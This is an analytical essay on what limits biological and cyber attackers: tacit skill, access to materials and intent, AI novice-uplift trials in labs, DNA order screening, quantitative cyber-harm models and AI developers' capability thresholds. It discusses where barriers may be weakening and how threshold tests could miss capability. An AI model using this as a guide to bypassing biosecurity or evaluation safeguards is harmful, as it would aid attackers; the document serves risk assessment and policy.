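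Some attackers don't need money from their victims. A spy only needs to copy the files, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and a saboteur wants to do damage. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) describes cyberattacks on dozens of water, wastewater and energy facilities in at least 12 American states. Investigators hadn't determined who was responsible, though Iran was a prime suspect. Town water systems often have no security specialists. They also often have small budgets and little that a thief could sell, which gives them some protection from criminals who want money but not from a government that wants to put pressure on Washington.

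## Hands-on skill, materials and intent in biology

A biological attack, like the sabotage of a water plant, doesn't have to make money, so the difficulty of cashing out can't explain why such attacks are rare. Since the 1980s only one act of bioterrorism has killed anyone, the contaminated letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, according to Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. Perhaps few people have the hands-on skill, the materials are hard to get, or hardly anyone wants to carry out an attack.

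### What written instructions leave out

Scholars of weapons programmes attribute much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and a distant plant had to produce. The plant received detailed protocols and samples, but its staff took five years to make the weapon. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work with them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments. The result still differed from the original.

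Some tacit knowledge belongs to one person, who may not realise which of her habits make an experiment work. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. An outsider who hires one expert, or reads everything the expert has published, therefore gets only part of what the original team knew.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of a Japanese cult. In a review of the book by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Egert points out how little a publication can convey. One controversial virus experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the article describing it was eight pages long.

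The state programmes are imperfect evidence about small groups, because making a reliable military weapon in quantity is harder than causing fear. They also show that the need for tacit knowledge can delay a determined state without stopping it, since the Soviet Union eventually produced hundreds of tons of one agent. Eden notes that a new gene-editing method appeared as the book was nearing completion, and asks whether the book's argument will still hold for such tools.

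### The money and failures of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult in the comparison, had plenty of money and the will to kill. From the late 1980s to the mid-1990s it spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons of mass destruction, including chemical weapons, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm. Its two nerve gas attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people. But it never made a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, despite impressive resources and dedicated staff, as Rosenau (2001) explains in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*.

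Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed former members of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) summarises their findings. Danzig said that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", but the cult's chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology. Contamination spoiled the cult's production, and its equipment for spreading the product failed. Leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please the founder.

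Lack of money therefore barely limited Aum, because the cult could have made little use of another million dollars. It's less clear that lack of skill was the only thing holding it back. Rosenau thinks a paranoid, fantasy-prone cult is a bad place for sound scientific judgement, so a better-run group might have got further with the same people and budget.

The chief biologist's background also matters for what AI might change. According to the evidence review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts in adjacent fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist working outside his specialty might gain more from a chatbot than a beginner would, since he can already handle equipment and recognise some bad advice. But the published randomised laboratory trials have recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about someone like him.

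### How quickly people can learn

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, rejects the idea that inexperience is a reliable safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak separate routine laboratory work from expert judgement. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They contend that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine skills. Americans earned about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international genetic engineering competition each year.

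They don't show that a beginner with those skills could complete a whole attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that each stage of making a weapon requires different expertise, and that someone has to make the stages work together.

Experts also disagree about how many people already have the skills. Olvera asked two of them how many Americans could misuse the published genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more if he included companies. Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, started with a larger population that included industry but estimated only 40 to 70. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 85, mainly because the two disagreed about the difficulty of one laboratory step and whether colleagues would notice the work. Both calculations are rough and depend heavily on judgements about tacit knowledge that nobody has tested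 well.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio, arguing that much of what people call tacit knowledge consists of separate elements that a model can put into words. To support this, they questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory procedure and judged the guidance accurate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a beginner can't tell accurate guidance from inaccurate, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone the skill to carry them out. Conversations with a model can't settle this disagreement because they don't test whether anyone can carry out the procedure.

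### Planning studies with 2023 models

The first well-known experiments, published in early 2024, involved no laboratory work. RAND had 36 people plan a biological attack on paper, some using language models and the internet and others the internet alone. Expert graders found no significant difference between the two groups' plans, and none was workable. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and let half of each group use GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

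These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Both used models from 2023, and some of RAND's planners ran into refusals that a determined attacker might have avoided by using a different model. The studies also graded only documents, so they did not test whether anyone would have failed in the laboratory.

Later models have given novices much more help with written and computer-based work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better working alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered the AI's performance. The same seems to have happened in hacking contests, where inexperienced teams did worse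 with agents.

### Novices in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of hands-on work, a randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

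The five laboratory tasks together represent the process of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. Staff assessing the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biological answers, so refusals should have affected the result less than in RAND's study.

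The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The difference in growing cells just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025), but this comparison is weaker evidence because AI may have influenced who kept attending. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

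AI users got further through the tasks even when they didn't finish them. At 21 of the 22 tracked steps, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for judging whether AI works.

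Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If the 27% prediction had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect that many experts expected from the models of mid-2025. But with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a moderate effect, one that doubled the odds of success.

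The internet-only group's results give some support to both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. More than half of these beginners learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. That supports SecureBio's view of basic skills. Yet fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks, even with a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise. People can learn one skill fairly quickly and still have a poor chance of completing every step in a sequence.

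Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Videos can show movements that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

### Wrong advice and the models of 2026

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with RAND to compare the AI group's conversations and notebooks on one of the core tasks. Before the hands-on part of that task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, an analytical step that a good model should be able to do.

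The trial had recorded 56 of the 77 AI users as asking for the correct materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the correct materials in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve of the 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, not the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Since 59% of those who chose correctly failed, better advice could have doubled the number of successes on this task and still left most people unable to do it.

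Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift, but they did not test the newer models with new volunteers. In early 2026 Anthropic ran a trial of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 biologists, who had far more training than the earlier participants. Those using the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet. Graders judged none of the protocols fully workable.

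The studies tested different generations of AI on different kinds of work.

| Study | Models tested | Kind of work | Measured effect of AI | Value for models of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 2023 | Planning on paper | None detectable | Very little |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, from 2023 | Written tasks | Small, not significant | Very little |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Laboratory work | None on the main outcome, modest signs of progress | Good baseline for people without AI, probably too low for AI users |
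| Zhang and colleagues | Several, before late 2026 | Tasks on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy | Large gains on such tasks probably continue |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Written protocols by experts | 0.64 against 0.37 | The most recent, but not laboratory work |

The internet-only results from the Active Site trial will go out of date more slowly than the AI results, because they depend on how hard the work is for a person without a model. A new trial could compare its AI group with roughly the same internet-only result of 6.6%. Participants in the original trial got its newest models in August 2025, one of them four days before the trial ended. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developers released four new leading models during the trial.

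In reflections published by METR, one of the trial's researchers proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading biology benchmarks, so he considers a shortage of skilled organisers a bigger obstacle than money. Finding volunteers doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. More than 2,000 people registered for the study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), and the researchers selected 527 red teams from them to test a model in four weapons-related fields. The trial researcher also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether laboratory trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Real attackers could have more time to learn how to use the models, but they wouldn't be provided with a laboratory.

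### Access to materials

Hong and colleagues deliberately left obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory out of their trial, so it didn't measure how much those steps hold people back. A person could have every skill the trial tested and still lack a dangerous organism or a place to work with it.

Governments limit access to dangerous organisms directly. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register before it can hold any pathogen or toxin on an official list, and the government vets the people who will have access. These rules are meant to keep samples where someone is accountable for them.

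Screening of synthetic DNA orders aims to stop people from getting around access rules by buying a dangerous organism's genetic material. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Because many scientists buy DNA instead of making it, suppliers are a possible chokepoint, as a few banks were for the spam trade. Published tests have found this screening imperfect.

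The law on screening was unsettled at the start of 2026. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but a May 2025 presidential order instructed officials to revise or replace it. The government's AI plan two months later called for a similar requirement with stronger enforcement. British guidance, issued in October 2024, was voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a biotechnology law that would make screening compulsory in the EU. None of these measures placed suppliers under a general legal duty to screen.

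Controls on materials may also make the skill constraint tighter. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls force a covert programme to buy from many different sources, so its equipment and supplies may not work well together. The staff then have to do more experiments to make them fit, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. Judging the controls only by whether they kept every item from a programme would miss this effect.

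AI could conceivably loosen the materials constraint as well. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lists three abilities that developers should watch for: coaching people in laboratory work, discovering dangerous viruses, and helping to plan an operation and get past existing defences. None of the laboratory trials measured the third ability.

### What a failed attempt costs

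A failed attempt in the hacking campaign of autumn 2026 cost about $4 in AI charges, whereas a failed attempt in biology uses up time and materials and makes the work harder to keep secret.

The Active Site trial gives some idea of how long laboratory attempts take. Participants had up to 156 hours each, and about 94% didn't complete the core tasks. Suppose someone working alone had an independent 5% chance of success in each eight-week attempt. They would need an average of 20 attempts, which would take about three years, and would have to pay for a laboratory throughout. A hacker whose agents had the same chance of success per attempt could make 20 attempts for about $80.

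It is harder to put a monetary value on secrecy. Physical work needs a place, equipment and deliveries, which other people may notice, and the longer the work continues, the more chances they have to notice. Accidents are another danger. One Aum member fell into a vat of a toxin and nearly drowned, although he showed no sign of poisoning.

Even the fear of discovery can set a programme back. According to CNAS, the Japanese police were remarkably lax in pursuing Aum, yet their occasional actions caused the cult to shelve its weapons work several times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds similar interruptions in Iraq and the Soviet Union, where a pending inspection could lead a programme to stop work, move its equipment or destroy documents and stocks. She argues that such disruptions do particular damage in biology because living material is sensitive to changes in its surroundings. Moving can also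 cause a loss of tacit knowledge, as happened when Aum moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, according to Egert's review of her book. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, to provide for on-site inspections, which could disrupt programmes even without detecting them.

These costs don't stop everyone. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum, and Danzig found it striking that the cult "kept coming back to this". The example of 20 independent attempts also assumes that the person doesn't get better at the work over three years, which is unlikely because people learn from failure. High costs per attempt probably reduce the number of people who keep trying more than they protect against a patient group with money.

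AI could reduce the time and materials people lose to failed experiments by helping them work out what went wrong. In the trial, the AI group needed fewer attempts to succeed at growing cells. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks, published by OpenAI after the trial, that test how well AI agents interpret raw results from everyday experiments. The tasks reflect the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work, which tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss. If models became reliable at this kind of work, a beginner could learn more from each failure but would still lose the time and materials spent on it.

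### Whether the barriers will fall together

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects the practical barriers to last. Since the 1980s, she notes, people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons, and they have misjudged what was holding programmes back. She thinks current assessments of AI repeat the mistake by concentrating on the earliest stage. Turning a biological agent into a weapon takes further stages, each with its own problems. A tool that helps with one stage may add little to the chance of completing them all.

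This history deserves considerable weight, but the earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI. A gene-editing tool does one job and needs someone who can use it, whereas a language model can advise on almost every stage, including the organisation and planning that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks outsiders underrate. Small improvements at many steps can multiply into a large one. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, because models can help people troubleshoot procedures and can replace some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

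Automated laboratories could remove more of the hands-on work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. The person asking needs much less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, refilled its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, and the study did not test novices.

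Developers have also begun to test models as laboratory workers, not only as advisers. Turner (2026) reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* that the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra included a simulated exercise in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check its results. In cyber offence, the change from advising people to doing the work probably made a large difference. A similar change in biology would require laboratory machines, which cost far more than a rented computer. The owner of an automated laboratory can check its users and refuse suspicious requests, so automation might replace a skill constraint with an access constraint.

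The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This prediction is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the forecasters expected barriers other than novices' laboratory skill to offset much of any gain in that skill.

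Repeating the trial with current models would test part of the disagreement. If a quarter of the AI group completed the core tasks and the internet-only group stayed near 7%, it would be hard to argue that models can't make up for beginners' inexperience. If AI users again did better at single tasks but no better at completing all three, that would support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on integration. Neither result would show how an attacker would get materials or complete the stages after the laboratory work.

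### How few people want such weapons

Biological attacks may be rare mostly because few people have wanted to carry them out. The practitioners Olvera interviewed consider biological weapons a bad choice for almost any purpose. An attacker can't control when or where a contagious disease spreads, and it may reach his own side. Olvera argues that people who want to do harm usually weigh the drawbacks against the benefits and choose something cheaper and more predictable. AI makes the alternatives easier too, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive by comparison.

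This reasoning applies better to people with ordinary political or personal aims than to a cult that hopes to bring about the end of the world, because such a cult might not mind losing control of a disease. Danzig compared the danger from cults to Russian roulette, since most hold strange beliefs and hurt nobody outside the group, but one may turn out to be "loaded".

Researchers have very few cases to study. Bleek describes Aum's programme as one of only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread airborne biological weapons, the other being the 2001 letters. Such a short record provides little evidence about the worst case. If no terrorist has started an epidemic in 40 years, and the annual chance of one stayed the same throughout, the record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any annual chance from almost zero to about 7%. We can't use the historical record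 alone to distinguish an alarming 7% annual chance from a 0.001% chance, which would mean one such event in 100,000 years on average. This is why numerical risk models rely heavily on expert judgement.

Even when few people want to cause an epidemic, making the skill more common raises the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people in the world want to cause one and 1% of them could manage it, which makes two dangerous people. If AI raised the share to 10%, there would be 20, with no change in the number who want to do it. Rare intent keeps the total low, but the total still grows tenfold. The exception would be if nobody had both the wish and the persistence to use the new capability.

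Intent may also depend on difficulty. If people choose their methods by weighing costs against benefits, as Olvera says, some will have dismissed biological weapons because the work looked hopeless. Making the work easier could change their minds, unless their other options became easier by at least as much. The record of past attacks and failed programmes can't show how many such people there are, because it doesn't include those who gave up the idea before starting.

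## How constraints shift, and what risk models capture

If AI made laboratory work easier, some people who had dismissed a biological attack as hopeless might attempt one, and they would then face the next obstacle, such as getting the materials. Because easing one constraint exposes another, any statement about what holds attackers back will eventually go out of date.

In software security, constraints can shift quickly. Finding unknown flaws in programs used to depend on a small number of experts. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed new flaws in open-source software. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, discovery "has stopped being the constraint" for defenders, who now lack people to check and fix the reported flaws. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute concluded that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone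 was doubling within months. An assessment of what AI can't yet do in a break-in may therefore be out of date within a year.

### Three ways a constraint can shift

A falling cost may have little effect at first and then a large one. In the invented population of websites used earlier, a million sites were worth $20 each to a thief, and a successful break-in cost about $50. If that cost fell to $21, none of those sites would become worth attacking, and an analyst might conclude that cheaper attacks don't matter. If it fell to $19, all million sites would become worth attacking. Real sites vary more in value, so the change would be more gradual.

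Progress in ability can follow the same pattern. Anterola and colleagues compare successive models on the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with a smaller budget) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
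| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The rise from 1.7 steps to 16 would have helped an attacker who needed the whole chain only if he could do the remaining steps himself.

Two inputs can also limit an operation jointly. The campaign that could write and deliver 1,000 posts a day would have gained nothing from more writing or more delivery alone, but doubling both would have doubled its audience. Someone who tested the inputs one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was limiting. Anterola and colleagues see a risk of this kind in biology. They think the physical and hands-on stages limit attackers now, but that several are weakening at once because AI can help non-experts design experiments and guide people through laboratory work. They therefore treat the protection from the weakest stage as temporary. None of the projects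 they cite demonstrated a complete attack.

An input can stop mattering when another replaces it. Bitcoin did much of what money mules had done, and paid AI agents now replace hours of a hacker's labour. After such a change, the old indicator can still look reassuring. Police who judged the threat from the supply of mules could have missed the growth of ransomware, which needed far fewer of them. Automated laboratories could make a count of trained biologists equally misleading.

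### When attackers and defenders both spend more

Defenders can buy better tools too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked who gains when both sides invest more. In their analysis, better tools have the same effect as more spending, since each hour of searching finds more flaws.

Their model assumes the defender's software has a fixed number of flaws. Each side finds a random selection of them, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* of the *N* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*). The table applies this formula to 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

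| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

As both sides invest more in searching for flaws, the attacker at first has more to use, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has found so many that few are left for the attacker, and further investment favours the defender.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the period, that the two sides find flaws independently, and that each extra hour of searching is as productive as the last until no flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that relaxing the last two assumptions doesn't change the basic pattern. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Their finds may overlap in this way with AI, because attackers and defenders can often use the same models.

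A more doubtful assumption today is that a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose each side finds 90 of the 100 flaws but the defender has time to fix only 30. The attacker then keeps 63 usable flaws, instead of the 9 that would remain if the defender fixed all 90. The shortage of maintainers that Aspen Digital describes could therefore delay the point when spending favours defenders. Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI may also help with repairs. In a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI agents found and patched unknown flaws, according to *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025).

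Other contests may never reach the stage that favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, then ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. To escape this, the defender would need so many interceptors that they would get in each other's way. The shift towards defence in the software model requires a defender who can eventually cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens for later work, so their result for software flaws doesn't show who would gain if those attacks became cheaper.

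### How two risk models estimate harm

Quantitative risk models try to estimate how much harm such changes would cause. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025) covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It estimates the yearly harm in each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The modellers first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, then asked raters how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems from two sets of security tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

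The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The group discussed the answers in an online workshop, and then everyone estimated again. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. To cover the other eight scenarios, the modellers had an AI model play five experts with different professional backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

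According to these estimates, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI raters thought the tools might hinder skilled attackers. But the modellers also found that the AI raters tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which pulled some averages down. The reduction is therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

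The human and AI-simulated experts both rated the small-company scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm was more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts' estimates were also too low in the other eight scenarios, the published increases for those scenarios are too small.

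In their explanations, the raters mention narrow bottlenecks, and AI would matter a great deal more once it got past them. For an attack on a large electricity company, the AI raters thought that 2025 models could not help much with the most sophisticated work, but that a model able to solve every test problem probably could. Models have quickly come closer to that level. By July 2026 the best score on Cybench was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, up from 55% for the model used as the state of the art in the December paper.

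Raters also named obstacles that better AI might not remove. Some human experts thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang was getting accepted, and noted that the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. More attacks would also attract more police attention. The size of a ransom depends mainly on what the victim can afford, and the decision to pay often depends on company policy. These limits are consistent with the payment records, in which claimed attacks rose but income did not.

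Anterola and colleagues apply their formula (attempts × chance of success × harm) to cybercrime as a whole. They start from an estimate that it costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide this among ten types of attack. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, 10% of which succeed and cause $10,000 of harm each. They suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to any paying customer, would add 20% more attempts, 12% of which would succeed. That comes to 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion of extra harm.

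The extra harm from additional attempts alone is $67.9 billion across all ten types. If existing phishers' success rate also rose to 12%, phishing alone would add another $16 billion. The model also bases the number of additional attempts on the number criminals already make, and Anterola and colleagues concede that agents could break this link by letting one person launch far more attacks.

### Are the numbers more than guesses?

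Nobody has data linking a score on a security test to a number of crimes, so the estimates rest on judgement. At least one expert in the December 2025 study estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its starting value, apparently overlooking the starting value provided. The modellers accept that their figures are too uncertain to use directly in decisions. They say publishing them is still useful because experts can see exactly where they disagree when they compare specific numbers, but not when they are given only a verdict of "high risk". They also consider comparisons between scenarios more useful than the totals.

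This defence is weaker in biology. Cybersecurity experts can check some of their guesses against records of real attacks, but there have been almost no biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore give no numerical threshold for biology, but they describe the evidence needed, above all estimates of how much AI helps at the stages that currently limit attackers. Large gains in planning or answering written questions should not trigger the threshold by themselves, because they may barely change the chance of completing an attack.

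Another objection is that the stages of an attack are not independent, because success at each one depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and complete each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half complete each stage 10% of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But 36.5% of attacks would succeed, because the skilled half would complete all three stages far more often than the averages suggest.

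The modellers reply that multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one describes only the attackers who got through the earlier steps. In this example those probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, and their product is 36.5%. The December 2025 study asked its experts to estimate probabilities this way. It also fixed the AI's test score, which accounts for some of the connection between steps. The mathematics is sound, but the method relies on experts being able to imagine how the attackers who get through each step differ from the rest. Anterola and colleagues admit that their cyber model neglects the connection between stages. For biology, they propose separate estimates for each level of attacker.

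Neither model accounts for how defenders would respond. The December 2025 modellers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues say their figure is too high because it leaves out the defensive response. In their test, if defensive AI prevented 75% of the extra harm from phishing and other simple crime, the total would fall by more than half, from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives reason to think that the right correction would change as attackers and defenders spend more.

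### Thresholds based on cost

AI companies rely more on thresholds than on estimates of total harm to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In December 2025, nine of the twelve safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Few of the policies specify how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve companies below 25% on specifying this limit.

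Some thresholds are based on how much AI speeds up one kind of work. One of OpenAI's applies when a model helps produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A similar threshold for cyber offence could apply when a model cuts the cost of finding a new software flaw to a tenth. Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' cyber thresholds, none of which includes a price, but OpenAI's wording about removing "bottlenecks to scaling" expresses a similar idea.

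A cost threshold is useful because outside auditors could repeat the measurement and because cost affects which targets a criminal finds worth attacking. But it measures only one input. A tenfold drop in the cost of finding flaws saves little for an operation that spends a tenth of its money on finding them and much more for one that spends nine-tenths, yet the threshold would treat both the same. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, makes a related point about evaluations, that discovering a flaw is different from carrying out an attack that achieves its goal. A threshold on discovery cost would also miss a model that does far more of the work after a break-in without making discovery cheaper.

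The baseline also matters, as it does for marginal risk. If each model is compared only with the previous one, two successive fivefold falls in cost would not cross a tenfold threshold. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biology threshold by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

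Supporters can answer that a cost threshold only needs to prompt a closer look at the other inputs. Anterola and colleagues defend their proposed threshold this way. A model crosses it by completing the whole simulated attack at least once in ten runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text in which companies measure AI use). This is better than a price for one step because it tests many steps together. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. Success rates also keep rising with the budget, so an attacker who spends more than the testers might complete an attack that the model failed to complete in testing.

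Even a good threshold works only if a company adopts it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members have published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold. In April, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and added the safeguards its framework required, while no rule in Anthropic's framework applied to the more capable Mythos Preview.

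### Petty crime and rare disasters

A model's assessed risk can depend on whether one adds up all the harm or looks for single disasters. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware, business fraud and ransomware against small companies. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk, and conclude that the harm from unrestricted public access would exceed it many times over. But the law's figure applies to a single incident, as they acknowledge, so losses from many separate frauds can't be added together to reach it.

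Counting only incidents that cost more than $1 billion reverses the result. In the model, these are attacks on critical infrastructure and on whole nations, and AI would add only about one such disaster every 380 years. These figures deserve little trust, because the same table implies about seven such disasters a year without AI, which seems far too many.

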